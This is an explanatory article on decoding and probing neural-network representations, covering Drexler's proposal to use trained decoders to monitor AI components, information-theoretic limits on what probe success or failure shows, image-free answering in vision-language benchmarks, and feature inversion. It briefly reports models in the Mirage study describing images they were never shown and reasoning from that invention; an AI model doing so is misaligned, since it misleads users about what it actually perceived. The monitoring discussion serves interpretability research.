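# Decoding what an opaque learned representation contains: what success or failure at a task shows

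## The proposal: train a learner to find out what a representation contains

Decoding a learned representation means training one machine-learning system to recover a chosen kind of information from the numbers that another computes internally. Researchers do this because people cannot read those numbers directly. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed the method as a way to monitor AI systems. His rule for interpreting the outcome was that a representation that supports image recognition must contain image information, and one that does not support it probably contains none. The second inference is much weaker than the first.

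### What a representation is, and why people cannot read it

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list. For example, a small network that classifies handwritten digits takes as input a grid of 784 grey values. The grid is one picture from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 such images. Two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, turn the grid into a stack of smaller grids. A third layer condenses the stack into a single list of several hundred numbers, and the last layer turns that list into ten scores, one for each digit.

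We can cut the network just before the last layer. The layers before the cut are the encoder. The list of numbers the encoder produces for a given picture is the representation, and each number is an activation. The last layer receives only this list, so any difference between the final scores for a 3 and an 8 must come from a difference between their lists. The cut could go between any two layers, and each choice gives a different encoder and a different representation. Other writers call a representation an embedding, a hidden state or a feature vector; Drexler's 2025 essay *LLMs and Beyond* lists about ten near-synonyms.

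Someone who prints out the list for a picture of a 3 will learn almost nothing from it. It might begin 0.00, 1.37, 0.00, 0.42 and continue for a page. Training adjusted the weights until the final scores came out right, and nothing in that process ties a particular number to a named concept. Opacity here means that a person cannot understand the numbers by inspecting them directly. Drexler treats opacity as normal in deep learning, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written that it sets generative AI apart from traditional software.

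Opacity depends on the reader, however. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) print a photograph of a lion next to a page of hexadecimal digits that encodes the same animal. The digits hold at least as much information as the photograph, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph. A computer can immediately turn the digits back into an image. Decoding methods rely on this difference, since numbers that mean nothing to a person can still be easy for another program to use.

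### The basic procedure

Suppose someone wants to know whether the digit network's representation records the thickness of the pen stroke. The network's task is to name the digit, so there is no particular reason to expect that it does. The experiment has six steps.

1. Freeze the network. Its weights stay as training left them, so nothing that happens later can change the representation.
2. Run many pictures through the encoder and store the list of numbers that comes out for each.
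3. Attach a label to each stored list. Here a short script can count the dark pixels in the original picture and mark the stroke as thick or thin, splitting the collection in half.
4. Train a decoder to predict the label, using most of the stored lists. The decoder gets the list and never the picture.
5. Test the decoder on lists from pictures that played no part in its training. A decoder with many adjustable weights can memorise its training examples, and fresh pictures guard against the crudest form of this.
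6. Compare the score with guessing. Half the pictures count as thick, so a guesser would be right half the time.

If the decoder is right about 80 percent of the fresh pictures, something in the list varies with the label.

The simplest decoder is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "thick" if the total is above zero. For a label with more than two values, it computes one such total per value and converts the totals into probabilities with the softmax function. In Alain and Bengio's notation, the output is softmax(W*h* + *b*), where *h* is the representation, W holds the weights and *b* holds the constants. Training adjusts W and *b* to minimise the usual penalty for putting low probability on the right answer. For a linear decoder this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best,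 and this can be ruled out as a reason when a decoder fails. Researchers call a small decoder of this kind, trained to predict one labelled property, a probe.

Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which take a reading without changing what they measure, and they block the probe's training signal from reaching the network. Freezing a trained network also saves a lot of time, because its representations can be stored and reused. On one larger image network, they could process about 100 pictures a second by running the network and about 6,000 a second by reading saved representations from disk.

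The comparison in the last step needs care. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, asks what to make of a probe that scores 87.8. We can't interpret that score without a baseline. If nine pictures in ten had thin strokes, always answering "thin" would score higher. Belinkov also describes the procedure formally, where *f* is the original network, *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) is its representation of input *x* at layer *l*, and *g* is the decoder, which maps *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) to a guess about the property *z*. People tend to report the score as a fact about the network *f* only, but it also depends on the decoder *g*, the data that trained the network, and the labelled data that trained and tested the decoder.

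Alain and Bengio's results on a digit network like the one described above show why guessing is a weak baseline. The probes predicted the digit, so guessing would be wrong about 90 percent of the time. Before the network was trained, when its weights were still random, probe error was already 8 percent early in the network and fell to 2 percent deeper in. The random layers had made the digits easier to separate, so a good score at some layer does not show that training put anything there.

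### Where the method came from

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) point out in *Probing artificial neural networks* that neuroscientists trained decoders on brains before anyone trained them on artificial networks. One early case resembles the digit example. A functional MRI scanner measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, and a typical voxel in the primary visual cortex contains roughly 40,000 neurons. Different neurons there respond to lines at different angles. According to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, researchers had assumed that each voxel contained such a mixture of these neurons that it would respond equally to every angle. Kamitani and Tong found in 2005 that some voxels responded slightly more to certain angles. A single voxel was not necessarily informative, but a linear classifier that combined the weak signals from many voxels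 could identify which angle a person was looking at. In a network, too, a property may be spread so thinly over hundreds of activations that no single one shows it.

Work on artificial networks followed about a decade later. Belinkov traces it to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016 several groups did the same with representations of sentences, and Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image networks, calling the classifiers "linear classifier probes".

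Alain and Bengio were more interested in how well each layer suited the network's own task than in listing what the layer contained. Their best-known measurements come from ResNet-50, a deep network trained to sort photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection. A linear probe for the category was wrong 99 percent of the time at the input, 94 percent after the first block of layers, 77 percent about halfway through and 31 percent at the last block. The improvement was almost perfectly steady, although the training did not require it at the intermediate layers.

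They also used probes to look for a fault in a 128-layer digit network. The network was too deep to train in the ordinary way, and they added a connection that skipped the first half. It then trained, but probes in the bypassed half showed that no useful signal was passing through it, even though its weights were not zero. Here they were already inferring from a decoder's failure that a signal was absent. They also note briefly that the labels need not be the ones the network was trained on, so a probe can test for information about any chosen factor at any point in a network, which is very nearly what Drexler proposes.

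### What Drexler proposed

*Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, mainly argues that very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. It could instead consist of many task-focused systems, or services, that people combine as needed. One worry is that each service would be a black box. Drexler agrees in the report's ninth section that it would be unwise to assume future systems will be transparent. He argues that people can still understand and control them at the level of function, by knowing what each component receives, does and passes on.

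Most of the section is about measures that work from outside, without anyone having to look at a vector. Developers can limit what information enters a component. They can train it with access to an efficient outside resource, such as a separate physical model, so that it does not develop an equivalent ability internally and its use of that ability becomes visible. They can also watch which services a system calls on. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production could ask for help with food preparation without attracting attention, but requests for help with making neurotoxins might set off a warning.

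Section 9.6 is the exception, and it is only three sentences long. The first makes the modest claim that deep learning "can sometimes provide insight" into the content of opaque, learned representations. The second proposes training a learner to try to extract and apply a particular kind of information, in order to monitor whether that information is present. The third is the image-recognition example.

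The method tests for "a particular kind of information", so somebody has to decide beforehand what to look for, and it will not list everything a representation holds. Drexler writes of deep learning in general, which allows decoders far more powerful than a linear probe. The learner must also "apply" the extracted information, so the information has to be useful for some task. In the example the task is recognising images, and a representation supports it if a decoder given only the representation does better than it would without it. The decoder's designer need not know how the encoder arranges the information. Even here, Drexler treats the representation in terms of what a learner can do with it.

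The decoder is meant for monitoring, so unlike one built for a single experiment, it has to keep working as the system changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that a probe trained at one point in a network's training works less well at another. Anyone who updates the network would have to retrain the decoder, or at least check it.

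Drexler also restricts the proposal to representations that are opaque "but not adversarially opaque". The section does not define this phrase, but the natural reading is that it excludes cases where a design, a training pressure or an agent works against decoding. Even within that limit, he says only that deep learning can "sometimes" help and that the learner will "attempt" to extract the information. He draws a stronger conclusion from success than from failure. If the learner succeeds, the representation "must" contain image information, but if it fails, the representation "likely" contains none. The section ends with a general disclaimer that listing possible control measures does not mean any of them is necessary or sufficient.

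In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report in light of large language models. He restated the thesis of the ninth section and judged current applications consistent with it, but did not return to the decoding proposal. The closest he has come to it is an online comment about AI systems that exchange messages, whether in words or in vectors. He wrote that it is reasonable to expect that strong learners could interpret these messages for people, and that this is worth pursuing, but that "it seems unwise to rely on it".

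### Two claims

The rule makes one claim about success and another about failure.

If a decoder does a task better with the representation than without it, the representation contains information that bears on the task. This follows almost from logic alone. The representation is the decoder's only source of facts about a new picture, so if the decoder beats a well-informed guesser, the numbers in the representation must vary with the answer. The success doesn't show which information the decoder used. In the pen-stroke experiment, the labels came from counting dark pixels, and a 1 generally takes less ink than an 8. A decoder could beat guessing by working out which digit was in the picture, which the representation certainly records, even if the representation held no trace of stroke thickness itself. It would then be predicting the label, which was a poor measure of stroke thickness.

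Drexler claims that if the decoder does no better, the representation probably lacks the information. Belinkov quotes two early studies that interpret failure similarly. One says that low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". In the other, Adi and colleagues conclude that the property is absent, or at least "not encoded in a useful way". More recently, Barez and colleagues took a stricter view. They say low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to extract it, and they list concluding from low accuracy that a property is not encoded among the inappropriate uses of probing.

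The ResNet-50 measurements show that a probe can fail even when the information is present. At the input, the probe was wrong 99 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing among a thousand categories. But the input is the photograph itself, and ResNet-50 shows that a deep decoder working from all the pixels can identify the category. To keep their probes small, Alain and Bengio had reduced the data to one number per channel, which leaves three numbers at the input, and no linear rule on three numbers will tell a thousand kinds of object apart. So how strongly a decoder's failure suggests that information is absent depends on how capable the decoder was and how much of the representation it received. This matters for monitoring whenever the aim is to show that a component does *not* carry something, such as the location of its users.

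## What follows when a representation supports image recognition

Drexler's claim about success is a short argument:

1. The decoder gets its facts about a new picture only from the representation.
2. The decoder names the objects in new pictures more accurately than someone who always gives the most common name.
3. Therefore the representation contains information about the pictures.

Information theory proves that the conclusion follows from the premises and gives a minimum for how much information the representation must contain, though that minimum is tiny compared with the size of a picture. The premise about where the decoder gets its information needs checking each time, because a system that answers questions about pictures can often work out the answer from the question alone.

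### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. Let Y be the name of the object in a random picture. If each name *y* has probability *p*(*y*), the entropy of Y in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*y*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A choice among 1,000 equally likely names has log<sub>2</sub> 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, which is roughly how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find the right name. Uneven odds lower the entropy. If nine digits in ten have thin pen strokes, the label "thick or thin" has only 0.47 bits, because "thin" is usually right.

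Now let R be the representation. H(Y | R) is the average uncertainty about the name that remains for someone who knows R. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R).

The mutual information between a property Y and a representation R is zero if they are statistically independent, and positive otherwise. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) defines a representation as encoding a property if their mutual information exceeds some threshold. This definition doesn't mention a decoder, so information can be present even if no practical decoder could extract it.

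### Why success proves that information is present

Call the picture X and the decoder's guess Ŷ. The experiment then forms a chain:

Y → X → R → Ŷ.

The encoder receives the picture but not the label, and the decoder receives the representation but not the picture. Each item in the chain therefore depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. For any such chain A → B → C, the data-processing inequality gives I(A; C) ≤ I(A; B), so processing B into C cannot add information about A.

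The proof takes a few lines. There are two ways to add up the information that B and C together hold about A, and they must give the same total:

I(A; B) + I(A; C | B) = I(A; C) + I(A; B | C).

C depends on A only through B, so C adds no information about A once B is known, and I(A; C | B) is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so I(A; B | C) is at least zero. Therefore, I(A; B) is at least as large as I(A; C).

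Applying the inequality twice to the experiment gives

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; R) ≤ I(X; R).

The guesses cannot contain more information about the name than the representation does, and the representation cannot contain more information about the name than it does about the picture. If the guesses were independent of the true names, their expected accuracy could not exceed the share of the most common name. So if a decoder beats this share on enough pictures to rule out luck, its guesses must depend on the names. The mutual information between names and guesses, I(Y; Ŷ), is then positive, so the mutual information between pictures and representations, I(X; R), must be positive too.

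This holds whatever the decoder's size or training. A powerful decoder may contain a great deal of general information about lions, but that information is the same for every picture, so it can't supply the facts that distinguish one picture from another. Drexler relies on the same principle when he argues for controls at the boundaries between components: "A component cannot transfer information that it does not have".

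### How much information a good score guarantees

Fano's inequality turns an error rate into a number of bits. Suppose a decoder chooses among K names and is wrong a fraction *e* of the time. Someone who knows its guess and wants the true name must first find out whether the guess is right. That takes at most *h*(*e*) bits on average, where *h*(*e*) = −*e* log<sub>2</sub> *e* − (1 − *e*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*). If the guess is wrong, they must also find the true name among the K − 1 others. So

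H(Y | Ŷ) ≤ *h*(*e*) + *e* log<sub>2</sub>(K − 1).

With equally likely names, subtracting this from the entropy of the name gives

I(X; R) ≥ log<sub>2</sub> K − *h*(*e*) − *e* log<sub>2</sub>(K − 1).

For 1,000 names and an error rate of 10 percent, the minimum is 9.97 − 0.47 − 1.00, or about 8.5 bits.

The same formula applies to the linear probes that Alain and Bengio trained on ResNet-50, if we treat the thousand categories as equally common.

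| Position of the probe | Error | Information guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 99% | 0.02 bits |
| After the first block | 94% | 0.3 bits |
| About halfway | 77% | 1.5 bits |
| Last block | 31% | 6.0 bits |

The guaranteed minimum of information about the picture grows with depth, although by the data-processing inequality the actual amount can only shrink or stay the same from one block to the next. Near the input, the actual amount may be far higher than this minimum.

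Even 8.5 bits is very little. An uncompressed colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel for each of three colours, takes up 1,204,224 bits, about 140,000 times as much. Compressed to a hundredth of that size, it would still take up about 12,000 bits.

A representation can support image recognition perfectly while containing only the category. For example, an encoder could output just the category of each picture, as a number from 1 to 1,000, and a decoder could name every category correctly by looking the number up in a list. But every picture of a lion would produce the same number, so the representation wouldn't show whether the lion was sleeping or running, or whether a person was standing nearby. Even a perfect score on a naming task with 1,000 answers can't guarantee that the representation holds more than 9.97 bits of information about the picture. Experiments that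 reconstruct whole pictures provide evidence that real recognition networks usually keep much more than the category.

Harder visual tasks can also depend on only a small part of the information in an image. *ScienceArena* (2026) describes a test of twelve vision-capable systems on twelve olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology that depended on an image. The systems averaged 72.75 percent with the image and 49.85 percent with no visual information. With an accurate written description instead of the image, they averaged only about one point less than with the image, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In chemistry, they scored five points higher with the image than with the description. The set of questions was small, but the descriptions evidently contained most of the information these systems used. A decoder could therefore succeed on such questions even if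 the representation contained little more than a good caption does.

The only proven part of Drexler's conclusion is that the representation contains information that helps with the answers in the test. A good score at naming objects doesn't show whether the representation records faces or locations.

### Two meanings of "supports"

A representation may support the task the system already performs. ResNet-50 names objects in images, and its last layer does this using the representation just before it. That layer is already a trained decoder, so no new one is needed, and the network's ordinary accuracy is the evidence that the representation supports image recognition.

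A representation may also support a new task, which an outside learner performs after training on the frozen representation. An example is reading stroke thickness from a digit network. Drexler's proposal to train a learner to extract and apply information describes a new task, while his image-recognition example fits either meaning of "support".

The proof covers both cases, but the inference can fail differently in each. When the evidence is the system's own performance, information may reach the output without passing through the representation in question. In Alain and Bengio's 128-layer digit network, for example, the useful signal bypassed the first half of the layers, so it would have been wrong to treat the network's success as evidence about those layers. The inference works only if every route from the picture to the answer passes through the representation.

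An outside learner avoids this problem, because the experimenter decides what it receives. Su and Zhang require that the decoder take the representation as its only input. They point out that if the decoder had other observations, those could fill in whatever the representation left ambiguous, and success would no longer depend only on the representation and the decoder. However, an outside learner's success does not show whether the system itself uses the information. Separate experiments are needed to test that.

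### Image questions answered without images

Many current systems receive a question along with the picture, and the text alone can be enough to infer the answer. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk whose answer options strongly favour "gray", so a model can choose "gray" without using the picture.

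The wording can also get into the representation. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two families of vision-language models. Dual encoders process the picture and the text separately, so the image representation can be studied on its own. Autoregressive models feed the picture and the question together into a language model. Activations inside that language model may record the question, and a decoder given only those activations could output the right answer without any information from the picture.

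The simplest check is to remove the image and ask the same question again. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues did this in *Mirage* (2026) with four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks, without telling the models that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy they had with the images. They often described the missing image in detail and reasoned from that description.

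Those percentages include lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance score *c* from both accuracies:

(accuracy without image − *c*) / (accuracy with image − *c*).

For one small model, the ratios on two benchmarks were 0.83 and 0.85 before the correction and 0.27 and 0.66 after it. The correction also matters for the *Mirage* results. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 was right 44 percent of the time without images and 65.5 percent with them. The raw ratio is 67 percent, and correcting for the 20 percent expected by chance lowers it to 52 percent. Guessing explains some of the effect, but the model kept about half of its advantage over chance without images.

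How much the image adds to accuracy depends heavily on the kind of question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,751 questions from ten sources, once with the image and once without. The table gives average accuracy for five of the sources.

| Source and subject | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA, text in photographs | 9% | 84% |
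| DocVQA, scanned documents | 12% | 89% |
| ReXVQA, chest X-rays | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA, microscope images | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, expert medicine | 41% | 43% |

A question about the total on an invoice is almost impossible to answer without the invoice, while a medical question often includes a patient's history and a few plausible diagnoses. The averages are rough because a limit on output length cut off long answers and GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79 percent of the questions without images, so the comparison depends mostly on the other four models. The limit may also explain why images added only about a point on MedXpertQA-MM. In the *Mirage* study, GPT-5.1 had room for extended reasoning, and images raised its score on the same benchmark by more than 20 points.

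Ahmed and colleagues also found that at least one of the five models answered correctly without the image on 46 percent of the questions. Chance inflates this figure. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was right 61 percent of the time, but at least one of five random guessers would be right 70 percent of the time. Open-ended questions, excluding those with yes-or-no answers, are more informative because guessing rarely produces the right words. At least one model was right on 17.5 percent of them.

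In other tests, scores without images ranged from perfect to near zero. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100 percent without images on a multiple-choice task about volume with a fixed layout, while on some other tasks models lost up to 60 points. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote open-ended questions about things that people infer at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two others. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6 to 6.6 percent when they removed the pictures and videos. On the questions with still pictures, it fell from 55.6 to 2.4 percent. Only 4 of the 522 questions got a correct answer in all three attempts without pictures or videos.

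Models can answer without the picture because they learned in training what the answers to such questions usually are. Drexler allows for this, since he expects information to be absent from a system's outputs only if it was absent from the inputs "in both training and use". Removing the picture at test time removes the information specific to that picture, but not what the model learned about similar ones.

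### Repairing the premise

The premise that the decoder has no other source is too strict for systems like these, but a weaker one will do: the decoder does better with the representation than the best possible decoder that has all the same other inputs and lacks the representation. If Q stands for the other inputs, such as the question, this means that

I(Y; R | Q) = H(Y | Q) − H(Y | Q, R) > 0.

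For someone who already knows the question Q, the representation R still reduces uncertainty about the name. With Q fixed, the name, the picture and R form the same chain as before, so by the data-processing inequality R contains information about the picture. This holds even when the encoder mixes Q into R.

Models learn by minimising their log loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gives to the right answer. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the information the image adds once the question is known equals the lowest possible loss for a model that ignores the image minus the lowest possible loss for one that uses it. One can therefore estimate this information by training one decoder with the representation and another without it, then subtracting the first decoder's loss from the second's.

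The difference between accuracy with and without the representation is only an estimate of what the representation contributes. If the decoder used without it is weak, the representation will look more informative than it is. In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on questions about chest X-rays, with all the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The wording of the questions held far more clues than an untrained guesser would have found. Asking a model to guess can also underestimate how well it does without the image. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when it was told the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when the image was simply left out.

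A safer comparison keeps the decoder the same and swaps the picture. The decoder answers each question once with the right representation and once with the representation of another picture that could have come with the same question. If the representation held no information about the answer beyond what the question provides, the swap would not change accuracy on average. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the representation holds such information, however badly the decoder guesses without a picture. Ahmed and colleagues prove a related lower bound by comparing how much the right picture and several wrong ones raise the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. With K pictures in the comparison, the bound cannot exceed log<sub>2</sub> K bits, so five pictures can demonstrate at most 2.3 bits.

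### Image information of an unintended kind

A decoder can pass all these tests and still rely on something in the picture unrelated to the object. In the best-known case, reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a classifier that seemed to recognize horses well. About a fifth of the horse photographs in its collection had a source tag in a lower corner, and the classifier had learned to rely on the tag. It stopped recognizing the horses when the researchers cut the tag out of these photographs, and it classified a picture of a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it.

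The tag is part of the picture, so the classifier had image information, and Drexler's conclusion holds as he worded it. The classifier's score would not support the stronger conclusion that its representation recorded what horses look like. Removing the whole picture would not show whether the classifier relied on the tag or the horse, because both would disappear.

The same difficulty affects newer benchmarks that ask models to combine several images. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, checked 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks, using two AI models and a human who settled disagreements. The text alone was enough to answer 3.0 percent of the questions, and one image was enough for another 21.2 percent. Blanking all the images would expose only the questions that need no image, so the researchers showed one image at a time and turned the others grey. Across 23 open models, a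 single image gave a median of 78 percent of the benefit of all the images on questions flagged as answerable from the text or one image, and 18 percent on questions kept because they needed several.

Su and Zhang found signs of a similar shortcut in a collection of drone videos, where the task is to recognize a drone's intent. They asked whether classifiers relied on the drone's motion towards or away from the camera. A classifier using appearance scored 0.66, while one using the drone's path across the frame scored 0.41. They could not change the motion without changing the rest of the video, so their evidence is correlational.

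A test for one kind of information therefore has to separate it from the cues that usually accompany it. For horses, the test needs pictures of horses without tags and pictures of other things with tags. If the decoder still finds the horses, the representation contains information about the animal itself, or at least about another cue that the experimenter has not thought to remove.

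## How much of the image can be recovered from a recognition network

Recognition networks keep much more information about a picture than they need to name the objects in it. Most of the evidence comes from feature inversion, which reconstructs the picture from the network's representation of it. Unlike a probe, which tests for one property chosen beforehand, a reconstructed picture can show information that nobody thought to test for.

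In 2015 researchers recovered blurry pictures with roughly the right colours from the last layer of a recognition network. Since late 2025 others have obtained sharp pictures from newer networks. A sharp picture is harder to interpret than a blurry one, because a modern image generator can add convincing detail that the representation never contained.

### Searching for a matching picture

The older of the two main methods needs no trained decoder. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's representation of the new picture was close to that of the original. If Φ(*x*) is the representation of a picture *x* and Φ<sub>0</sub> is the representation of the original, the method looks for the *x* that minimises

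‖Φ(*x*) − Φ<sub>0</sub>‖² / ‖Φ<sub>0</sub>‖² + λ<sub>α</sub> R<sub>α</sub>(*x*) + λ<sub>V</sub> R<sub>V</sub>(*x*),

leaving aside a constant that scales the pixel values. The first term is the mismatch between the two representations. The other two are the image prior, a rough assumption about what pictures look like:

R<sub>α</sub>(*x*) = Σ |*x*<sub>i,j</sub>|<sup>6</sup>

R<sub>V</sub>(*x*) = Σ [(*x*<sub>i,j+1</sub> − *x*<sub>i,j</sub>)² + (*x*<sub>i+1,j</sub> − *x*<sub>i,j</sub>)²]

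R<sub>α</sub> penalises extreme pixel values, and R<sub>V</sub> favours smooth pictures by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. The weights λ<sub>α</sub> and λ<sub>V</sub> set how much each penalty counts. Each step calculates how the total would change with each pixel, then changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

The prior is necessary because many different pixel arrays have almost the same representation. For the last layer of the network they studied, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the reconstruction's representation differed from the original's by an average of 8.5 percent of the typical distance between two pictures' representations. With the smoothness penalty a hundred times weaker, the difference fell to 5.3 percent, but the reconstructions barely looked like natural images. A picture can therefore match the representation closely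 without resembling the original.

### Training a decoder to draw the picture

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, the decoder *f*, to turn representations back into pictures. They trained it to minimise the average squared error, E‖*x* − *f*(Φ(*x*))‖², over a large collection of pictures. Training is slow, but the trained decoder takes only about 5 milliseconds per picture, compared with about 6 seconds for the search.

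When several pictures share a representation, the decoder must give the same answer for all of them. Let *m* be the average of these pictures, with common pictures counting for more than rare ones. For any answer *c*,

E‖*x* − *c*‖² = E‖*x* − *m*‖² + ‖*m* − *c*‖²,

where the expectation covers only the pictures that share the representation. The first term on the right does not depend on *c*, so the best possible answer is the average itself. Dosovitskiy and Brox call it the expected pre-image. If a representation fits a red car and a blue car equally well, the best answer under squared error is a purple car.

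The blur in a reconstruction is informative because features shared by every picture compatible with the representation come out clearly, while features that differ between those pictures blur together or turn grey. A weak decoder adds blur of its own, so the blur gives only an upper limit on how much the representation has lost.

Clear features need more caution, because the average also reflects which pictures are common. Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted HOG, an older hand-designed description of the edges in a picture. They computed it from greyscale copies, so it contained no colour information. The decoder still coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly much of the time, because it had learned what colour they usually are. It left some other areas, such as people, grey and occasionally chose a wrong colour. A correct colour in a reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that the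 representation contained that colour.

### What survived in AlexNet

Both teams inverted near-copies of AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, FC6 to FC8, in which every output can depend on the whole picture. FC8 outputs one score per category. The later layers hold far fewer numbers than the input, which has about 155,000 pixel values.

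| Layer output | Numbers | Search for a matching picture | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 69,984 | Almost a copy | Very close to the original |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 9,216 | Faithful but fuzzy | Similar, with fine detail lost |
| FC6 and FC7 | 4,096 each | Parts of the object, rearranged or repeated | Blurry, with colours and rough positions right |
| FC8 | 1,000 | Some recognisable parts, sometimes repeated | Blurrier, with colours and rough positions still right |

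The search produced sharper pictures from the fully connected layers but lost the colours and positions, which the trained decoder recovered from the same layers. Someone who had only the search results might have concluded that the network discards colour and position. The search minimises the mismatch between representations, and a wrong colour adds little to that mismatch if it changes the representation only slightly. The decoder was trained to minimise the error in the picture itself, which a wrong colour increases a lot.

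With HOG, the decoder guessed the colours, but FC8 must have contained information about them. When Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple in a photograph to green and to blue, the colours of the pictures reconstructed from FC8 changed too. If the decoder had only learned what colour apples usually are, nothing would have led it to draw a blue one.

The same holds for the network's predicted probabilities, since converting the FC8 scores into probabilities loses only a constant added to every score. Most of the information about the picture was in the small probabilities of categories outside the top five. For example, slightly raised probabilities for strawberries and fire engines would be evidence of something red. The full list of probabilities can carry far more information than a category name alone, which can carry at most 9.97 bits.

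When Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced all the non-zero activations in FC6 with a single fixed value, the reconstructions hardly changed. Nearly all the recoverable information was in which of the 4,096 activations were zero, and that pattern can hold at most 4,096 bits.

To estimate how much information AlexNet's training had discarded, they also trained AlexNet's own weights to help with reconstruction. Reconstructions from the later layers improved greatly, and those from the fifth convolutional layer became almost perfect. The layers could evidently hold more of the image than they did when the network was trained to classify.

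### Vision transformers

AlexNet passes a picture through smaller and smaller layers, but many later recognition networks do not. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and keeps a separate list of activations for each patch from the first layer to the last. In the common ViT-B/16 model, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours has 768 values, and the network keeps 768 activations for it. The last layer therefore has about as many numbers as the picture, so the size of the layers does not force the network to discard information. Researchers have also built classifiers that are exactly invertible.

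In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) inverted four pretrained transformers. ViT, DeiT III and Swin classify pictures, and DETR finds objects and draws boxes around them. The table gives results for decoders trained directly on squared error. The typical pixel error is the root mean squared error as a share of the full brightness range. PSNR expresses squared error in decibels and is higher for better copies. SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical pictures.

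| Network and stage | Typical pixel error | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III, final encoder output | 7% | 24.0 | 0.70 |
| ViT, final encoder output | 9% | 22.2 | 0.64 |
| Swin, last stage | 13% | 18.2 | 0.47 |
| DETR, encoder | 21% | 14.1 | 0.45 |
| DETR, decoder | 25% | 12.3 | 0.41 |

Unlike DETR, ViT and DeiT III kept most of the visible picture to the end of the network. The DETR figures come from a different set of photographs, but the gap is large.

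Rathjens and colleagues repeated the apple experiment on a larger scale by recolouring objects such as buses, bears and stop signs. In the ViT reconstructions, the odd colours survived at every stage. In DETR, they faded in the encoder and had practically vanished by the decoder, where a green stop sign came out red and a grey giraffe came out yellow. When the researchers recoloured whole pictures, ViT classified them less accurately, while DETR detected objects as well as before. This is consistent with DETR having discarded the colours, but the evidence is indirect, since a network may also retain information without using it.

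Rathjens and colleagues' results for Swin show how averaging can make a representation look poorer than it is. When a decoder reconstructed pictures directly from Swin's last stage, Swin recognised only 17 percent of them. Rathjens and colleagues also trained a chain of smaller decoders, each of which undoes one stage. Swin recognised 46 percent of the chain's pictures, although they had a larger pixel error, about 17 percent. The direct decoder tended to fill uncertain areas with grey, which keeps the squared error low but hides what the object is.

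### What the answer scores reveal

Current systems that answer questions about pictures have a counterpart to AlexNet's small probabilities in their logits, the scores they compute for every word or word fragment that could come next. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed three vision-language models computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured objects and asked them to say in one word whether a certain object was there. They then trained linear probes to predict other facts about the scene from the internal activations or from the highest logits for that word. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

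| Available to the probe | Colour of the object in question | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 2.00 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 1.78 |
| Top 30–40 logits | 84% | 1.51 |
| About 15 times as many logits | 85% | 0.84 |
| Internal activations, best layer | 85% | 0.60 |

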